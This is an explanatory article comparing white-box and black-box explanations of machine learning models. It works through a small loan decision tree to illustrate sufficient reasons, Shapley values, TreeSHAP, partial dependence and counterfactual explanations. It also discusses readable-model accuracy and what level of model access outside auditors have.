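# White-box and black-box explanation of machine learning models: trade-offs and scaling

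## What white-box and black-box explanation mean

A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a decision or a photograph into a label, using rules or numbers that a training procedure derived from data. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models to make decisions about people. Those people, and the engineers who maintain the models, often want to know why a model produced a particular output. A white-box explanation is based on the model's internal structure, such as the splits of a tree, the weights in an equation, or the activity inside a neural network. To produce a black-box explanation, someone only runs the model on various inputs, records the outputs, and infers from the pattern what the output depends on.

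Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, made this distinction for visual analytics, the field that uses interactive graphics to help people reason about data. Their white-box option is to draw the trained model's structure, which they suggest for models that are already transparent, such as decision trees. Their black-box option is to draw only the relationship between input and output. An analyst can do this by feeding in one chosen item, by varying a single feature (one recorded property of the input) and tracking the output, or by looking at many features together. The inputs can come from the training data, from held-out test data, or from the analyst, who might make up a patient with particular lab values.

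Krause and colleagues also distinguish a model's structure from the representation of it that a person looks at. A graph of outputs against inputs is a representation, and an analyst can draw one without access to the structure. Access to the structure doesn't guarantee a usable representation either. A model with thousands of classification rules is hard to interpret, even though rules are considered highly interpretable. On this account, transparency is a property of the model and comes in degrees, while interpretability is a property of the representation.

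Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats scope as independent of whether a method uses the model's internals, so white-box and black-box explanations can each be local or global.

### Four kinds of model

A decision tree tests one feature of the input at each internal node, follows the branch that matches the result, and gives its answer at a leaf. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) assumes that every possible input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, so the conditions along that path guarantee the answer. State and colleagues call decision trees inherently transparent, unless the trees are large.

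A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Raising feature xⱼ by one unit while holding the others constant changes the output by βⱼ, so each weight explains one feature's effect on the output. In the lecture slides *White-box Model Interpretation*, Silva (2025) warns that this interpretation fails when features are correlated. In a model of house prices, floor area and number of rooms are so closely related that their weights become unstable and can even change sign, although the predicted prices remain good.

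An ensemble combines the votes or scores of several smaller models. The best-known example is the random forest, a collection of decision trees. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes a version in which the trees decide the answer by majority vote. Each tree may be short enough to follow, but the forest's answer depends on all of them.

A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result on. The weights stay fixed after training, while the units' values, called activations, depend on the input. Unlike a weight in a linear model, a weight deep inside a network has an effect on the output that varies with the activations around it.

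### Three uses of the word "white-box"

In machine learning, "white-box" can describe a model, access to a model, or an explanation of a model, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

When "white-box" describes a model, it means that a person can follow the model directly. Silva uses the term this way for linear models, short decision trees and decision rules. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses it for models that are understandable by design. "Readable model" is a less ambiguous term for the same thing.

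Auditors use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe how much of a system an investigator can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, its activations and the ability to train it further. Black-box access allows an auditor only to choose inputs and analyse outputs, and grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put them in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

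A white-box explanation is computed from the model's internals. Much of the literature calls methods that use these internals "model-specific" and methods that need only inputs and outputs "model-agnostic."

Large neural networks show why the distinction matters. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. In November it released the weights of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone with enough storage can now inspect every number in either model. Reading through Kimi K3 at one number per second would take nearly 89,000 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what the numbers do together. Access to the model's internals makes a white-box explanation possible, but the model is not readable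 as it stands, so someone has to compute that explanation.

"Black-box" is similarly ambiguous. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model as one whose decision process is opaque to the people concerned with it. Kimi K3 fits that definition even for an auditor who has downloaded all its weights and so has white-box access.

A model can also be readable but closed to outsiders. A lender may use a few rules that any loan officer could follow, but keep them secret so that competitors cannot copy them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method for this situation. It explains each refusal with a true reason taken from the model's rules and discloses as little as possible about the rest. The applicant receives a white-box explanation, though only the lender needs white-box access.

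Surrogate models are harder to classify as white-box or black-box. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate another model's outputs. Silva describes how researchers trained a support vector machine, a classifier that is hard to read directly, to predict whether a chemistry experiment would succeed. They then trained a decision tree on its predictions and read the tree. This gives a white-box explanation of the tree but a black-box explanation of the support vector machine, because the tree was trained only on that model's outputs. The value of the black-box explanation depends on the tree's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the support vector machine. State and colleagues call their own software, which reasons over decision trees, model-agnostic only where a surrogate tree has high enough fidelity.

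### A loan tree small enough to read and to test

Consider a lender whose model takes three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant's income is high, whether their debt is high, and whether they have a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. If income is high, the model approves the loan unless debt is high. If income is low, it approves only with a guarantor. As a decision tree the model has seven nodes, three that test a feature and four that hold an answer:

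```
Is income high?
├── yes: Is debt high?
│        ├── yes: decline
│        └── no:  approve
└── no:  Is there a guarantor?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  decline
```

Three yes/no inputs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different applicants, so a person without access to the tree can run the model on every one of them and write down the results:

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
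| high | low | yes | approve |
| high | low | no | approve |
| high | high | yes | decline |
| high | high | no | decline |
| low | low | yes | approve |
| low | low | no | decline |
| low | high | yes | approve |
| low | high | no | decline |

The drawing shows the model's structure, and the table shows its behaviour. Each is a complete global explanation in the sense that it determines what the model will do for any applicant, but the drawing contains information that the table does not. A different tree could test for the guarantor first, then income, then debt where it still affects the answer. That tree would need eleven nodes and give the same eight answers, so nobody could tell from the table which of the two trees the lender is running.

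Suppose an applicant has high income, low debt and a guarantor. The root tests income, which is high, so the model tests debt next. Debt is low, so the model approves the loan without checking for a guarantor. This path gives a local explanation: the model approved the loan because income is high and debt is low.

Another explanation is also correct. The applicant has low debt and a guarantor, which is enough for approval at any income. If income is high, the model approves because debt is low, and if income is low, it approves because there is a guarantor. Low debt plus a guarantor is therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Formally, a set S of features is sufficient for the output f(v) on an input v if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in S.

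Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require a sufficient reason to be minimal, so that dropping any part of it would break the guarantee. Both reasons meet this requirement. Low debt alone is not enough, because the model declines an applicant with low debt, low income and no guarantor. The model also declines an applicant with high debt, high income and a guarantor, so high income and a guarantor are not enough, either separately or together. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* works through the same function with letters in place of the loan terms, and finds the same two minimal reasons for this case and no others.

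Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason as the disjunction of all the minimal reasons. For this applicant, it is low debt together with either high income or a guarantor. Low debt is necessary because it appears in both minimal reasons. If the applicant's debt were high and nothing else changed, the model would decline the loan. High income is not necessary, since this applicant could lose it and still get the loan. The path alone does not show this difference because it lists high income and low debt side by side.

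A path can also test more features than the prediction requires. In the eleven-node tree, the same applicant's path tests all three features, although two are enough. Izza and colleagues give a similar example from a textbook, a seven-node tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. For a short follow-up message from a known author, the path tests length, thread and author, but length and author are enough to predict "reads". A path is always sufficient for the prediction, but it may not be minimal. It also depends on the order in which the tree tests the features, whereas the sufficient reasons depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs.

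For the loan model, a person could find the sufficient reasons from the table as well as from the tree. One way is to look for the minimal changes that reverse the decision. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) explains classifiers this way without using their internals. The example applicant has two such changes: raising the debt, or both lowering the income and removing the guarantor. As Izza and colleagues describe, each minimal sufficient reason includes at least one feature from every minimal change, and no feature can be dropped without missing one of the changes. Here, each reason must include debt and either income or the guarantor, so these are the same two reasons as above.

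A lender can choose which correct reason to report, and that choice can serve its own interests. Zhong and colleagues require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it includes all the conditions of a rule the model applied, but not to be minimal or to list every reason. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender may tell a young applicant that the reason was an income below 5,000 and an age of 20 or under. This is true of the model but hides the fact that age made no difference. The applicant would also get a notice that other reasons may exist.

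The agreement between tree and table depends on the size of the example. Every further yes/no input doubles the number of rows, and thirty of them give more than a billion. Trees grow too: Krause and colleagues observed in 2017 that they tend to become very large and hard to take in by eye, and that methods made for one kind of model are hard to generalise to others. Beyond toy examples, the two approaches part on these questions:

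- Does a technique for explaining one kind of model work on another kind, or does someone have to redesign it?
- How large can a model become before people can no longer read its structure?
- How fast does the cost of computing an explanation grow with the model and with the number of features?
- What can anyone conclude about inputs on which nobody has run the model?
- When researchers try both approaches on the same model or the same task, which gives the better results?

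## The case for using a model's internal structure

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for relying on internal structure, which is that courts, hospitals and lenders should use a readable model instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. Even when a model is too large to read, access to its splits or weights lets people calculate some explanations exactly and lets outside auditors learn more than they could from outputs alone.

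### Readable models instead of explained ones

Rudin mainly criticizes surrogate models. If a readable surrogate matched an opaque model on every possible input, the owner could discard the opaque model and use the surrogate. If the owner still needs the opaque model, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and a defendant who receives an explanation cannot tell whether their own case is in that 10%.

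A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to its predictions, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores that the original model calculates without it.

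Rudin's criticism also covers some white-box explanations. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output, and software usually computes it from the network's internals. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on the same photograph. Each map shows which pixels were influential but not how they led to the label. So for Rudin, the model itself has to be readable, and access to its internals is not enough.

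Opaque models also cause practical problems for people who act on their outputs. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge would notice at once if the model were readable. It also requires more than 130 inputs per defendant, and if clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

Rudin's alternative for the same task has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, it makes both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS does. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

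share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidate lists without testing them. It finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

COMPAS is a weak baseline, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but not that three rules match the best model a computer could learn from the same records. Rudin also cites studies in which readable and standard methods predicted recidivism about equally well.

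She proposes two rules for governments. The stronger would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Rudin's critics mostly accept that surrogates are approximate but deny that this makes them useless. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from the process behind their judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps alongside the system's output, because they could better tell its correct answers from its mistakes.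 Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge experiments with the opposite result, including one in which explanations made the human-AI team perform worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends keeping local explanations and checking them systematically, as science does with expert judgement.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists can establish an opaque method's reliability without explaining it, provided that they can check its results independently with other methods. Astronomers can do this by comparing a learned algorithm's image of a black hole with images from other algorithms. A parole board has less to check a model's predictions against, because it never observes what the people it kept in prison would have done if released.

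Rudin's proof that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. In the loan example, low debt and a guarantor are enough for approval, and a person can say so without restating the tree. Rudin accepts that many methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, but objects to calling them explanations.

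### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, particularly for tables of data whose columns are meaningful to people. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted default just as well as black boxes, and her own team won a prize with one. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers could read the simpler models, so they were able to help her team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

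Her theoretical explanation uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a given class whose error is within a small margin θ of the lowest achievable error. If this set contains many different models, some of them are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the set provably contains a simpler model. Roughly, the set must contain a complex model and all the functions close to it, and simple functions must be able to approximate complex ones closely, so that at least one function near the complex model is simple.

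*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes from this reasoning that black-box models have no performance advantage over readable ones. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the claim to problems with noisy outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model predicts recidivism very well and many predict it about equally well. She agrees that extremely complex networks dominate on problems without this noise, including image recognition and language. A photograph of a chair, for instance, always shows a chair. Even when an accurate readable model exists, it may be hard to find.

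Most recent tests use additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add the curves' values to a constant: output = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Additive models can also fit patterns that a linear model cannot, such as a risk that falls with age and then levels off. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

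Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that opaque models performed slightly better than an additive model. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four kinds of opaque model averaged 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. The opaque models would therefore correctly order about 17 more of every 1,000 random positive-negative pairs than the additive model. Because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model, picking the best one for each dataset would probably widen the gap somewhat.

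Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, which occur when one feature's effect depends on another. The loan tree contains two. High income turns approval into refusal for an applicant with high debt and a guarantor, but turns refusal into approval for one with low debt and no guarantor. An additive model must give high income the same effect on the total in both cases, so it cannot reproduce this tree's decisions, whatever the cut-off.

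Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report in *TabArena* what looks like a much larger disadvantage for readable models. They reviewed 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks, and rated models with the Elo system used in chess. The highest-rated readable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features. It scored 1292, compared with 1532 for LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, and 1569 for RealMLP, a neural network. A 400-point gap means that the stronger model should win 91% of comparisons, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets and RealMLP on about 83%. The EBM still ranked above a tuned random forest, at 1201, and a linear model, at 919.

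Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not on the size of its wins. Erickson and colleagues also compared the models' errors, and found that the best model's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For yes/no predictions, they define error as 1 minus AUC. By that definition, Selbæk and Hammer's opaque models had an error of 0.083, which is 17% lower than their additive model's 0.100. The two studies therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest. Opaque models usually win, by a margin that is small in AUC but larger as a share of the remaining error.

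The loss in performance also depends on which readable model people choose. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. On one of its datasets, logistic regression, a linear classifier, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another ensemble of trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. A lender who tried only the linear model on that second dataset would greatly overestimate how much performance a readable model has to lose.

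Hospitals face this choice when they decide which patients need protection from falls. Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use a points-based checklist of 18 risk factors. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the additive format, recalculated the points and added some items from patients' records. AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while XGBoost reached 0.94. Because falls are rare, they had labelled patients as high or low risk mainly by how many intensive preventive measures the patients received. The AUCs therefore measure agreement with past care more than accuracy in predicting falls. The revised checklist was also less sensitive than XGBoost to changes in the definition of high risk.

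Some researchers have narrowed the gap by making each prediction readable while leaving part of the system opaque. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a predictor that fits a separate linear rule for every new case. A large pretrained network supplies the values that the rule should imitate and selects the training rows most similar to the case, but only the linear rule computes the output. In 386 evaluations, TICL³ trailed the network by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, in 266 of them. A person can read the rule for any one case, but Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain how the features influenced which rows were selected or how the coefficients were fitted.

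Additive models can also be less readable than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that such models are often not identifiable, meaning different sets of curves can fit equally well. For example, if two features nearly always rise and fall together, an effect can move from one curve to the other with little change in the model's predictions. Readers also need to know what the features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" score was too low. This simple explanation helps only an applicant who knows what the lender means by character.

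Readable models can also take more work to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and methods that search for a formula usually did best. For classification there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. An organisation therefore has to try several readable models before it can say how much accuracy it would lose by using one on its own data. Rudin's weaker rule, which would make organisations report that loss, fits this evidence better than assuming the loss is always zero or always large.

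### Shapley values for the loan applicant

Even when a model is too large for people to read, its internals can help them calculate exact explanations. The most widely used example is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. A feature's Shapley value is an attribution, a number for how much that feature contributed to the output.

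Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when someone reveals feature j after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect over all orders of revealing the features.

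Take the loan applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Assume that the three inputs are independent and that both values of each are equally likely. With nothing revealed, the average output is 1/2, because the model approves four of the eight possible applicants. It stays at 1/2 when only high income is known, and rises to 3/4 when only low debt or only the guarantor is known. High income with low debt gives 1, low debt with a guarantor gives 1, and high income with a guarantor gives 1/2. The six possible orders then produce these changes:

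| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | 0 | +1/2 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, debt | 0 | +1/2 | 0 |
| debt, income, guarantor | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| guarantor, income, debt | −1/4 | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The three values add up to 1/2, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 1/2.

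Income scores 0 even though the tree tests it first. The model approves half of the applicants with high income and half of those with low income, so income alone doesn't help predict the decision. Income determines whether the decision depends on debt or on having a guarantor. If the applicant is known to have low debt, learning that income is high makes approval certain. If the applicant is known to have a guarantor, learning that income is high makes approval less likely, because the decision then depends on the unknown debt instead of the guarantor. These two effects cancel in income's score.

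A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores a feature. If the applicant had no guarantor, the model would follow the same path to the same leaf, but the Shapley values would be 1/4 for income, 3/8 for debt and −1/8 for the guarantor question. Shapley values also reflect the outcomes on the branches that the applicant did not take.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the sum over subsets

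The formula for Shapley values covers every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Someone who can only run the model usually has to estimate the values from a sample of the subsets. In 2018, Scott Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Su-In Lee published TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute the exact values for decision trees. It uses the tree's splits to work through the leaves instead of the subsets.

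A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its prediction if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Shapley values add across summed models, so the algorithm can compute them for each leaf separately and add the results. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches it, so every other feature has a Shapley value of 0 for that leaf.

For each feature j on the path, the algorithm uses two numbers. The first, oⱼ, is 1 if the applicant meets the path's condition on that feature and 0 otherwise. The second, zⱼ, is the share of training cases at that split that meet the condition. If the features in S are known, the chance of reaching the leaf is the product of oⱼ for the known features on the path and zⱼ for the unknown ones.

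The largest saving comes from the Shapley weights, which depend only on the number of features in S. The algorithm can therefore combine all subsets of the same size into one running total. Let cₖ be the sum of these products over all sets of k known features chosen from the other features on the path. With d different features on the path, feature j receives from this leaf

leaf's answer × (oⱼ − zⱼ) × Σ [k! (d − k − 1)! / d!] × cₖ,

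where k runs from 0 to d − 1. TreeSHAP updates the totals as it moves down the tree, and at each leaf it takes out one feature at a time to calculate that feature's share.

Only the two "approve" leaves matter in the loan tree, because the others have an answer of 0. The path to the first leaf requires high income and low debt. The applicant meets both conditions, and each condition has a share of 1/2. For income, the totals come from debt alone, so c₀ is 1/2 and c₁ is 1. Both weights are 1/2, so income receives (1 − 1/2) × (1/4 + 1/2) = 3/8, and debt receives the same by symmetry. The path to the second leaf requires low income and a guarantor. The applicant fails the income condition but has a guarantor, so income receives (0 − 1/2) × (1/4 + 1/2) = −3/8. For the guarantor, c₀ is 1/2 and c₁ is 0, which gives (1 − 1/2) × 1/4 = 1/8.

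| Leaf | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt: approve | +3/8 | +3/8 | 0 |
| low income, guarantor: approve | −3/8 | 0 | +1/8 |
| Total | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The totals match the calculation over all six orders. They also show that income's total is zero because high income lets the applicant reach one approving leaf but rules out the other.

When an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, TreeSHAP combines the trees' Shapley values in the same way. For a random forest that decides by majority vote, these combined values explain the share of trees that vote for approval, not the final decision.

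The number of steps grows roughly as T × L × D², for T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps. If the data have 30 features, working through every subset at every leaf would take 1,000 × 64 × 2³⁰ steps, or about 69 trillion. Adding 20 features would multiply the 69 trillion by about a million but leave the 2.3 million unchanged, as long as the trees stayed the same size. The shortcut is specific to this kind of calculation, and some other questions about ensembles remain hard to answer even with full access to the trees.

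The values are exact only for a particular definition of v(S). The version above uses the shares of training cases at each split, while another fills in the unknown features from a set of background cases. The two can give different answers when features are correlated. To compare them, Selbæk and Hammer tried to rebuild the predictions of tree ensembles from the explanations alone, and found no detectable difference between the versions on their datasets. They also point out that checking the sum of the values doesn't test how an explanation divides credit among the features. For the loan applicant, any three numbers that add up to 1/2 would pass that check.

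Even exact Shapley values leave out part of what a complex model does. Selbæk and Hammer turned the Shapley values of their opaque models into one curve per feature and used the sum of the curves as a predictor. It reached an AUC of 0.895, close to the additive model's 0.900 and below the opaque models' 0.917. The curves had lost the interactions, which were the source of the opaque models' advantage. This result supports Rudin's advice when people will see only one curve per feature, because an additive model's curves fully determine its output, though its AUC is about 0.017 lower than the opaque models'.

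### What internal access lets an auditor learn

Casper and colleagues argue for giving outside auditors internal access. An auditor with black-box access sees only how a system behaved on the inputs they tried, so if they find no fault, they may have missed the inputs that would expose one. Explanations inferred from outputs can also mislead, for the reasons Rudin gives.

According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor can learn more with access to a model's weights and activations. Guiding the search for failures with this information finds more of them than trial and error. Studying the internal computation can show what information the model relies on, which suggests how it will behave on untested inputs. An auditor can train a copy of the model further to find out whether it has abilities that it does not normally display. Companies can also provide training data, documentation and their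 own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

The main objection is that sharing a model's internals could expose trade secrets or lead to the theft of its weights. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, under legal duties of confidentiality, without taking a copy of the model. They also want auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, since a finding of "no problems" means much less if the auditor could only send inputs and read outputs.

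Some auditors now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

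Employee-like access does not always include white-box access. An employee may be able to read internal documents and test results, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access, but not inspect a model's weights or activations. Readers of an embedded auditor's report therefore need to know which parts of the system the auditor examined.

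## The case for explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use readable models. Krause and colleagues argued in 2016 that organisations may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. If people can interpret a model by watching how its outputs respond to its inputs, its internal structure doesn't matter, and an organisation can train the most accurate model available and still explain it. Krause and colleagues offered two working tools as initial evidence but did not claim to have refuted the trade-off.

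Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, set out the practical advantages of black-box explanation. The most obvious is a free choice of model, because a black-box method puts no limit on the model's complexity. This matters for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The model has to handle a large vocabulary and combinations such as "not bad", and Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any short list of rules could do this accurately.

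Black-box methods also let people choose the features an explanation uses. Many text models convert each word into a long list of numbers, so even a simple model built on those numbers is unreadable. A black-box method can delete words from the text and report each word's effect on the output.

Because the method doesn't depend on the model, an organisation can replace one model with another without its staff having to learn a new form of explanation. It can also compare two candidate models side by side. Ribeiro and colleagues used bar charts of word weights to explain how two very different classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, judged the sentence "This is not bad." For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both had positive weights, because only the two together made the sentence positive.

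Ribeiro and colleagues accept that black-box explanation is unsuitable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation. Explanations of single outputs can seem to contradict one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature in different ways for different inputs. A user's corrections are also easier to build into a model whose structure is accessible.

The accuracy argument is strongest for text and images. On tabular data, readable models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones, so keeping the most accurate model may gain little. Even then, using a single form of explanation still has advantages.

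### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the model's average output when one feature is set to a chosen value in every row of the data. To calculate it for feature f and value v, an analyst overwrites f with v in all N rows, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs:

pdp_f(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(xᵢ), with feature f of every xᵢ set to v.

Repeating this for several values of v gives a curve. For the loan tree, suppose the data are the eight possible applicants, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. With income set to high in every row, the model approves the four applicants with low debt, so the average is 1/2. With income set to low, it approves the four with a guarantor, and the average is again 1/2.

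| Feature | Value | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Income | high | 1/2 |
| Income | low | 1/2 |
| Debt | low | 3/4 |
| Debt | high | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | yes | 3/4 |
| Guarantor | no | 1/4 |

The plot for income is flat, although the tree tests income first. A higher income helps some applicants and harms others, and the two effects cancel, as they did in income's Shapley value.

A two-feature plot can reveal what the average hides. Setting both income and debt in every row gives:

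| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Debt decides the outcome when income is high and has no effect when income is low. A plot of income and guarantor shows that the guarantor matters only when income is low. A plot of debt and guarantor has a value of 1 for an applicant with low debt and a guarantor, 1/2 for an applicant with only one of these advantages, and 0 for an applicant with neither, as if each advantage added 1/2. An analyst therefore has to include income in the pair to discover the interaction. There are only three pairs to plot here, but the hospital study described below has 398 features, which make 79,003 pairs.

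Another remedy is to look at individual cases. Prospector, an interactive tool from 2016, lets an analyst drag a slider to change one patient's values and see how the predicted risk changes. For a loan applicant with low debt and no guarantor, moving the income slider would immediately change a refusal to an approval.

Krause and colleagues describe how Prospector exposed a fault in a model of disease risk. They expected the predicted risk to rise with blood glucose, but the partial dependence curve dipped sharply at the average glucose level. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had that value. Whoever prepared the data had replaced missing measurements with the average, so an average value usually stood for a missing one. The curve located the problem, but to explain it the analysts also had to know how the missing values had been filled in.

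### The smallest change that reverses the output

Instead of averaging over many people, an analyst can ask what would have to change for one person to get a different answer. In their 2017 hospital study, Krause and colleagues define an explanation of an input v as the smallest set of changes e for which

L(v − e) ≠ L(v),

where L is the model's yes/no label. The label is "yes" when the model's score exceeds a threshold.

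The data recorded only whether each patient had received each drug, so the algorithm explains a prediction by removing drugs from the record. It removes the drug whose absence changes the score most, runs the model again, and repeats this until the label changes. If no single removal affects the score, it removes a drug at random. Finally, it restores any drug whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. For some patients the label never changes, and the explanation is the whole record.

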